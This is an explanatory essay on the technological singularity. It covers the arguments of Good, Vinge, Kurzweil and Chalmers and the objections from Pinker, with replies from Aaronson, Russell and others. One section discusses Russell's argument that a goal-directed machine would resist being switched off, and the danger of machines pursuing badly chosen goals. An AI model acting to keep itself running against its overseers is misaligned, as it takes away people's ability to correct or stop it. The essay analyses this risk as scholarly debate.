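# Pinker, Lanier and Dennett on the technological singularity, and the replies to them

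## The singularity thesis and the arguments for it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, exceeds what humans can predict or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity approaches infinity and the usual equations break down. Mathematicians applied it to technology in the 1950s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005, and by the summer of 2026 the heads of two AI companies, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, were announcing that the singularity had arrived. Its best-known opponents include the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who object on different grounds and do not all reject the same claim.

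A few related terms have narrower meanings. An intelligence explosion is the version of the idea in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's work makes the next system better at the same work, is the process that would produce it. Superintelligence means an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology as a whole progresses exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

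### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) traced the word "singularity" to a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled them discussing how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to faster ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

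The statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the thesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Some quotations of the passage omit this condition. Good also held that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

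Vinge made superhuman intelligence central to his definition of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches but would not reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named several routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected rapid change, and argued for it by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that run such simulations much faster still would outpace people roughly as people outpace animals.

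Vinge also gave the strongest statement of inevitability, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, economic or military, so a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. But he allowed that the Singularity might not be possible. In that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

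Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined the singularity more broadly, as change so rapid and profound that it makes "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his view, growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people with present-day brains. He expects those people to keep up by merging with their machines. He made the case at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can and 2045 for the singularity.

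### Three theses under one name

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were not making the same claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who belonged to Good's party, sorted the discussion into schools and gave each one a modest core claim and a strong claim. The division in Yudkowsky (2007) runs as follows:

- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore date new technologies with fair precision, artificial intelligence included.
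- **The event horizon** (Vinge). Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all: to know where a chess computer will move, a person would have to play as well as the computer.
- **The intelligence explosion** (Good, Yudkowsky). Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium, and that the process runs quickly up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

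Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the world of 2099. This contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what would happen after that arrival. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion thesis, under which progress should depart from the old trend once machines replace people as researchers.

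An objection to one thesis can therefore leave the others intact. If chip-making stalled for good, that would weaken Kurzweil's dated forecasts but leave Good's argument, which has no dates in it, largely unaffected. If AI research yielded less and less for each gain in the researchers' ability, that would seriously weaken Good's argument but matter less to someone who claims only that change has sped up since the Middle Ages. Later writers have also divided the intelligence explosion into types. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs on better software alone from loops that also need better chip designs or automated chip factories.

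### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with definitions, and they are stricter than everyday speech. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

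1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. The extension premise: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", as does the conclusion that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

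Chalmers offers two independent arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is based on brain emulation. The brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely. A close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight ought to be able to produce it faster. A reader may object, as the philosopher John Searle does, that a simulated brain would understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A system that produces superintelligent work will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

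The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain would still only match the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, because an engineer who has a working learning algorithm can usually find a better one. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that human intelligence is at a ceiling, either of intelligence as such or of what people can build. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and I agree, since either would be an odd coincidence.

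The amplification premise turns the argument into an induction. AI₁ is the first machine smarter than its makers. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its makers, and each later machine can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Logic alone does not settle whether the thesis is true. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, 49 generations make a hundredfold gain. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, a gain of 10 per cent leads only to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, it would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

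Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin, since it consists of one hand-picked example. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any wide scale, while the difference between what they design, a computer in one case and nothing much in the other, is enormous. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges this step, arguing that the thesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom overcomes the difficulty. The amplification premise is the weakest part of the argument, and Chalmers himself says that it is the most promising place for opponents to object.

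Chalmers has a fallback argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It starts from a specific ability that helps in building systems with more of that same ability, and programming is the obvious candidate. If people can build machines that program better than people do, programming ability will grow from one machine to the next, and so will any other ability that correlates with it. Which abilities do so has to be settled case by case. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to correlate with programming ability than the capacity to be happy is.

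The argument for a speed explosion supposes that processors double in speed for every two years of designers' work, and that the designers themselves run on the processors. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the series reaches its limit after four years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. Chalmers treats the speed explosion as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, but faster machines are his main reason for thinking that the later steps in intelligence would come quickly.

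"Absent defeaters" can look like a clause that makes the argument safe from refutation. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers lecture, read it so in an account for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology: the conclusion follows unless something gets in the way. Chalmers's paper rules this reading out, because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial. A defeater is only something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising an ability to create intelligent systems that they do have. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people may lose the wish to build such machines, or forbid them, and machines above the human level may decide that successors are not in their interest. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater. If each generation is unable to build a much better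 one, the amplification premise is simply false. (Chalmers admits in a footnote that resource limits blur the line.)

Chalmers regards motivational defeaters as the most likely obstacles, so he does not claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Vinge, by contrast, thought that competition would override any reluctance. Prinz (2013) also concluded from Chalmers's argument that superintelligence is likely but "not quite inevitable", and that on Chalmers's schedule nobody now alive has reason to expect to see it.

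This argument does not rely on extrapolating a trend. In 2010 Chalmers thought that the main obstacle to AI was software and that nobody was close to the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a bad guide to dates. Evidence that some exponential trend has slowed, or that an early forecast failed, is a reason to doubt the timing but does not challenge any of the premises. The argument also has academic supporters. Thorstad, who rejects the thesis, counts Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among its defenders.

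### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case, by contrast, does depend on growth curves. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two feedback loops in technological progress. First, people use the tools from one stage to build those of the next. Second, when a technology becomes more effective, people put more money into it, which speeds up its development further.

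In Kurzweil's model of computing, V is computing power per dollar and W is knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and both quantities grow exponentially. When spending on computers, N, is included, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW. He assumes that N also grows exponentially, so the growth rate kN increases over time, which is what he means by "double" exponential growth. He supports this with data on 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

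Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He calls this assumption conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply one another's effects. If each doubling of power required more than a doubling of knowledge, the same equations would give slower than exponential growth at constant spending.

From computing he generalises to technology as a whole, where the rate of progress, he says, doubles about every ten years. An example shows how much this implies. Let the progress of the year 2000 be one unit, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first ten years bring two units a year, 20 in all. The next ten bring four a year, another 40. Five more years at eight a year bring 40 again. That makes 100 units, a century of progress at the old pace, in 25 calendar years, which is the figure Kurzweil gives. Over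 ten decades the sum comes to 20,460, and this matches his claim that the twenty-first century will see some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (With the rate rising smoothly instead of in steps, the century's total is nearer 14,800.)

Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from a technology-policy centre, uses the same arithmetic against him. Doubling every ten years is growth of about 7 per cent a year, and if that had always been the rate, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have held as much progress as all of earlier human history. Kurzweil partly answers this by saying that the doubling time used to be longer, but his own figures are still hard to accept. He equates the twentieth century's progress with about 25 years at the rate of 2000. The decade after 2000 should then have brought between 14 and 20 such years, well over half the progress of a century that produced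 aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers. Few people who lived through that decade would say it did. Perhaps it did by some measure of progress, but Kurzweil does not define one for technology as a whole, and speed per dollar, which he can measure, covers much less.

### The dispute over the charts

The oldest objection, which Bess makes in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, is that exponential growth never lasts. Kurzweil anticipated it. He agrees that rabbits in a new country multiply only until the food runs out, and that every particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. But he argues that when one method runs out another takes over, so the successive S-curves produce continuing exponential growth. By his count, shrinking the transistors on a chip was the fifth way of building faster computers,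 after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He accepts that matter and energy impose physical limits, but thinks growth won't reach them this century.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent much of his career on S-curves, accepts that they stack but denies that this produces runaway exponential growth. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that a period of slow growth separates each S-curve from the next. In computing, these periods have evidently been short enough for Kurzweil's long-run curve to survive them, but they need not be short in every technology. A sympathetic *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* on the forum LessWrong complains that he cherry-picked his examples and left out plenty of technologies that have not followed the law.

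The sharpest dispute concerns the chart *Countdown to Singularity*, which plots major events in the history of life and technology, with years before the present on one axis and years until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines noticed that the line stopped some thirty years short of the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week.

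Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot cannot be extended into the future because its time axis cannot run past the present. He said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that projections should plot growth against ordinary time. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply undermines much of the chart's title, which describes a countdown, because the plot cannot show how far away a future event is.

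The line has another problem, even if nobody extends it, because the way people choose events can produce it. Suppose a historian lists events so that each is half as old as the one before: a million years ago, then 500,000, then 250,000, and so on. The wait until the next event is always half the event's age, and the points fall on a straight line. People tend to list events in something like this way, because they remember and subdivide what is recent and lump together what is remote. Someone in 1500 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, and it would have pointed to 1500. The straight line therefore shows that the listed events crowd towards the present, but it cannot by itself show how much of that crowding comes from real acceleration rather than from how people choose events.

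Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by plotting fifteen separate lists of key events together. Modis had assembled thirteen of them from different sources, most with 15 to 20 events each, and the other two were his own. All fifteen show the same trend, which rules out the suspicion that one man chose convenient events. The agreement is a weaker answer to the problem of perspective, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same point in time. Some of the acceleration must still be real, because more than two million years passed between the first stone tools and the beginning of farming, and only about ten thousand between farming and the computer. Perspective alone could not produce that difference. The lists support the core claim of accelerating change much better than they support a date for the singularity.

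Even the shape of the curve is disputed. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the series as a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite moment, whereas Kurzweil says that his exponentials never do. Modis fits the milestones to a logistic curve, an S-curve whose early part looks just like an exponential. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that he had worked on the acceleration of change for years before Kurzweil's book and had kept away from the singularity's followers because they sounded unscientific. His later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, checks the forecasts using twenty more years of data. An exponential trend would have put milestones comparable to the earlier ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. His logistic curve puts the next one at about 2033.

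That test is better than most in this dispute because it could have had the opposite result. But Modis still decides what ranks as a milestone, and a believer in the singularity could nominate something from the 2010s, when neural networks began to work well. Modis expects the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, so he disagrees with Kurzweil less about what is coming next than about whether change will keep accelerating.

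### Four claims that critics attack

People who argue for the singularity usually claim that it is possible, near and inevitable, and that it deserves attention now. Kurzweil makes all four claims. Vinge did too, though he held that a singularity was inevitable only if it was possible. Chalmers claims that a singularity is possible and deserves attention now, but he commits himself only to a timescale of centuries and does not address whether it is inevitable.

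Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The singularity could be possible but a thousand years off, or near but avoidable, in which case attention to it would be most worthwhile. The case for attention does not need a high probability either. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of so large an event is reason enough to think about it. Showing that the singularity is unlikely soon does not answer this argument. A critic would have to show that the chance is negligible, that thinking about it now does no good, or that doing so takes attention away from something more valuable.

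Steven Pinker, who works on language and the mind at Harvard, holds that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. He denies that the singularity is near or inevitable and thinks nobody has shown that it is possible. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, holds that people make technology and that it does not make itself, so he mainly disputes that the singularity is inevitable. He also doubts that it is near, because of the state of software, and thinks that believing in it does harm. Daniel Dennett, who wrote on consciousness and evolution and died in 2024, granted that a singularity is possible in principle but thought it remote. He denied that it deserves attention now, when people are coming to depend on AI tools and giving them unearned authority.

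## Pinker on imagined futures and the limits of processing power

In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, treated the idea as a new form of the old human wish to escape death. The magazine also asked well-known people for their opinions, and Pinker's was among the bluntest. He saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity. He wrote that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, all of which futurists had promised when he was a child and nobody had delivered. He added that sheer processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

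Pinker makes two arguments in these sentences, one about evidence and one about computers. A person could agree that imagining a future is not evidence for it and still think that enough computing power would produce superhuman machines.

### What the failed visions prove

Pinker is right that being able to imagine a technology does not mean it will arrive. People once imagined commuting by jet pack, which never became common. But Good, Chalmers and Kurzweil did not rely on that inference. Chalmers described a mechanism, and Kurzweil extended a measured trend. Either may be wrong, but a critic has to find the fault in the mechanism or the trend, and the absence of domed cities does not reveal one.

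The list can also be read as a sample, suggesting that bold forecasts about technology usually fail. A handful of remembered failures cannot establish how often such forecasts fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. Lists of this kind were already common. Edge's *Leading thinkers predict technologies that will turn the world upside-down* (2008) opens with flying cars, jetpacks and holidays on the moon, and then turns to new predictions.

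Pinker improved the argument in July 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker conceded that it is foolish to say what a technology will never do, as the moon landings showed. But he thought it equally foolish to extrapolate from imagination instead of from "the constraints, costs, and benefits". His new example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. It is physically possible, but would be very hard to build and of doubtful use.

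This version of Pinker's argument does apply to arguments that offer a mechanism. Nuclear reactors work, so there was a mechanism for the nuclear vacuum cleaner, but it never arrived because nobody had a good reason to pay for it. A defender of the singularity must therefore show that people will want such machines enough to overcome the difficulties. Vinge's answer was that competition would push people to build them, a pressure that never existed for nuclear vacuum cleaners. Pinker doubts that it exists for a complete artificial human either, given how hard it is to build a tool that does even one thing well, such as driving.

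Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing hard calculations. The sceptic might well ask why one machine should have such different powers, and how anyone could manage even one of them. Those doubts would have been right as advice to engineers at the start of a century's work, but wrong as proof that nobody could ever build a computer. Aaronson thinks much of his disagreement with Pinker is about timescale. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and treat the main disputes over AI's future as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than disagreements about the technology itself. That fits the argument over vacuum cleaners and computers well, but it fits Pinker's claims about what AI systems could not do less well, because we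 can check those claims against later systems.

Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile Torres and writes on threats to human survival, applied the point about imagination in reverse, arguing that a future's strangeness is no more evidence against it than its vividness is evidence for it. Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) has a chapter on existential threats, which lists robots that enslave people and AI that turns them into raw materials among the exotic new fears. Torres replied that sounding crazy is not evidence either way. Evolution sounds absurd to someone who has never seen the evidence, and so does the claim that a twin who flies to Saturn and back will have aged less than the one who stayed at home.

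Torres complained more broadly that Pinker had attacked weak opponents. The chapter sets optimists against pessimists, although many of the people who worry most about existential risk are enthusiastic about technology and expect enormous benefits from it. Torres also accused Pinker of taking quotations out of context and of relying on popular journalism instead of the scholarly literature. The second part of *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter* disputes his statement that few writers on technological risk consider what a "drumbeat of doom" does to the public. Pinker answered a later Salon article by Torres in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published by Why Evolution Is True. If Torres is right about the quotations, that is a fault in the chapter, but it does not make Pinker's theory of intelligence false. Pinker's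 exchanges with Aaronson and Stuart Russell test the theory better because these opponents could correct him.

### Intelligence as a set of devices

Most defenders of the singularity would accept the "pixie dust" remark. Chalmers saw software as the main obstacle to AI. Kurzweil is the most vulnerable to it, since he measures progress in computing by speed per dollar. The remark would count against the others only if it came with a theory of why intelligence is not something machines could have in ever larger amounts.

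Pinker has such a theory, and he states it most fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He holds the computational theory of mind, on which knowledge is a pattern in matter, reasoning is a physical operation on such patterns, and brains are only the most familiar systems that do it. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, had started from the same view of the mind. So he does not object in principle to the first step of Chalmers's argument, that a machine could match a human being.

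Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a quantity, which animals have a little of, people have more of, and a future machine could have without limit. In the 2019 essay he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning pieces of software that hold knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children, while computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting millions of records. Because different problems require different knowledge, he thinks it makes no sense to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

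In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a basketball tactic is clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, and a tactic that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

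An obvious objection is that Pinker himself defends IQ. The writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that he accepts *g*, the general factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on different mental tests. If *g* measures something real, perhaps a machine could have much more of it. In a reply that Aaronson posted, Pinker compared *g* to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but the total does not explain how bodies work, and nobody could use it to design a superathlete. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognize on sight, but which correspond to no actual physiology.

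Aaronson answered that this changes the question. If people would recognize something when they saw it, the idea of it is coherent, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. He saw no reason to think that the human brain is near the limit, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of food constrained its evolution. He had made the same point in 2018 in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, using the example of Isaac Newton, who had more general problem-solving ability than most people and was surely nowhere near the limit that physics sets.

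Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, accepted that intelligence has no single scale but still concluded that machines could outperform people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he noted that people dominate chimpanzees even though chimpanzees beat them at some short-term memory tasks. He then described how AI could become more general. In the board game Go, the players see the whole position, know all the rules and choose among a couple of hundred moves. In the real world, much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a plan lasting years involves trillions of muscle movements. AI researchers try to remove restrictions like those of Go one class at a time while keeping the quality of the decisions. A system free of all of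 them would outperform people in the real world as Go programs do on the board.

The physicist David Deutsch used the theory of computation to object to Pinker's view in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation Walker recorded after the release of ChatGPT. Deutsch argued that a universal computer can run any program, so some program must exist that does whatever a human mind does. Pinker agreed but thought this had little practical importance, because specialized machines are so much more efficient. He said nobody should expect ChatGPT to drive a car. Deutsch replied that manufacturers once built custom circuits for washing machines and now use general-purpose chips, because those became cheaper.

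Pinker denies that intelligence lies on a single scale, but this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than he supposes. Chalmers's fallback argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. A gadget that designs gadgets could have such an ability without being generally intelligent. To block the argument, Pinker has to show that the gadget would soon run short of something it needs, and he suggests knowledge.

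### Knowledge at the pace of the physical world

In the 2019 essay Pinker accuses believers of confusing a future AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and velocity of every particle and calculates everything else from them. A real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time. It forms explanations and tests them, and the tests take as long as the events being observed, so faster chips do not make a clinical trial finish sooner. He says understanding therefore does not follow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

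Aaronson tested the claim with a thought experiment. He imagined a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with fast copies of von Neumann and other great minds, it would become the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson chose this example because a believer in the computational theory of mind could not call it impossible, though he did not expect anyone to build AI this way.

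Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius outside his own field, and that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory of *n* binary digits is one of 2ⁿ candidates, a thousandfold gain in speed lets a blind search handle theories only about ten digits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson objected that the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because he would have all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. Aaronson is right on this point, since the example gives the simulation Einstein's quality of thought and then adds speed.

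Pinker's other reply is better. He argues that scientists who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait just as long for data from accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, so science would not advance a thousand times faster. The actual gain would depend on how much of the time needed for a discovery is spent thinking. If thinking takes 90 per cent of that time and experiments take the rest, the discovery would take about a tenth as long. If experiments take half the time, it would still take at least half as long.

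How much of a discovery's delay is due to slow thinking varies from case to case. Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's post, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years earlier. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who shares many of Pinker's doubts, asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910. He expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers, and doubted that anyone could know how much more even Einstein would have discovered with extra time.

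Deutsch, who thinks that machines with a human range of thought will one day exist, agrees with Pinker about the bottleneck. He told Walker that a runaway is among the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because improving hardware takes experiments. The argument is weaker for software, where the experiments run on computers. The need for experiments limits how fast an intelligence explosion could proceed, but a tenfold acceleration of science would still be an enormous change.

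### Whether a machine would resist its makers

A singularity could also put events beyond human control. Pinker responds that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. He argues that humans combine reasoning with a drive to dominate because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine need not have that drive. Even a malevolent computer would depend on people to build its processors and supply its power. Pinker answers "Don't build one" to the prospect of an all-powerful machine that nobody could switch off.

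Russell's side of the debate argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, even if it has no drive to dominate, because it cannot achieve the goal once it has stopped. Russell's own example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. Pinker stated this argument in the Future of Life Institute conversation and called it fallacious. He objected that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony.

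These examples show that a complex system need not preserve itself, but they do not refute the narrower claim about systems that plan. An iPhone has no plan that its destruction would interrupt. The bee fits Russell's reasoning rather well. He treats survival only as a means to a goal, so a creature whose goal is the colony's safety should give up its life when that serves the colony. The argument applies to a machine that pursues a lasting goal, works out the means for itself and understands that people can shut it down. Pinker can reply that people should build tools instead of such machines, and in the dialogue with Deutsch he said he prefers tools to "agents or rivals".

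The other danger is an accident, in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal and destroys whatever is in its way. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple request. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling such a machine "artificially stupid".

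Russell objected that this makes good behaviour part of the meaning of "intelligent". If the word means "acts as people would wish", there is no danger, but nobody knows how to build a machine that fits the definition. Engineers instead build optimizers and give them objectives. Adding more goals, as Pinker recommends, does not solve the problem, because several goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking can leave out something people care about.

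Aaronson found a tension in Pinker's position. If intelligence is separate from motivation, a machine could apply great intelligence to goals that look insane to people. Pinker could rightly answer that intelligence includes working out what people mean, so a very intelligent machine would know what its makers had intended. But by his own distinction, that knowledge would not by itself give the machine a reason to comply.

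That leaves the advice not to build such a machine, which Chalmers would count as a motivational defeater. Pinker expects people to be cautious because rich societies have become very good at safety. Deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the early twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. Aaronson pointed out in 2018 that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code. The safety record also comes from frequent accidents that society survived, so it is a weaker guide to a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to learn.

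### The 2019 list and the results of 2026

In 2019 Pinker gave the state of the technology as another reason for doubt. He wrote that AI systems worked only with well-defined inputs and outputs, huge training sets, a precise measure of success and an unchanging environment. They could not handle problems that required stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning, and each was an "idiot savant" with little ability to solve problems it was not designed for. He was describing the systems of the day, not predicting what later ones would do, so the description supports his scepticism less as it goes out of date.

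Mathematics tests the part about reasoning. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 had been impossible to answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent, so the errors cannot account for most of the rise.

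The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are relevant to whether AI systems can handle new problems. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

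These results make Pinker's statements about abstract and stepwise reasoning out of date, and they seriously weaken the picture of the idiot savant, since one model did well on both research mathematics and unfamiliar environments. They also bear on his remark about pixie dust. In 2019 Pinker already credited many successes to faster chips and more data, and in 2022 he admitted to Aaronson that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. Processing power has achieved more than he expected, but developers also changed how they train the models, so it is still an open question whether larger text predictors would be enough by themselves, which he doubted.

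One item on the list remains largely untested, because both benchmarks have a precise measure of success and much human work does not. The scores also don't address his claim that intelligence and motivation are separate, since they measure what a system can do and not what it will pursue. His argument about the pace of knowledge still holds too. A mathematical problem needs no laboratory, and a simulated environment responds as fast as the computer runs, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years.

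## Lanier on software, human agency and belief in AI

Pinker doubted as a psychologist that processing power could do all that its admirers expected. Jaron Lanier had raised a similar doubt eight years earlier as a programmer. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs that he found among his colleagues in computing and called cybernetic totalism. He listed six:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
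2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Computers will soon overtake people and gain command of life and matter, perhaps in about 2020.

The sixth belief is a version of the singularity. Lanier thought it followed from the other five unless the reasoning contained a flaw. The flaw he proposed was that believers confuse the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash and are hard to improve. He asked readers to judge this point separately from his philosophical objections.

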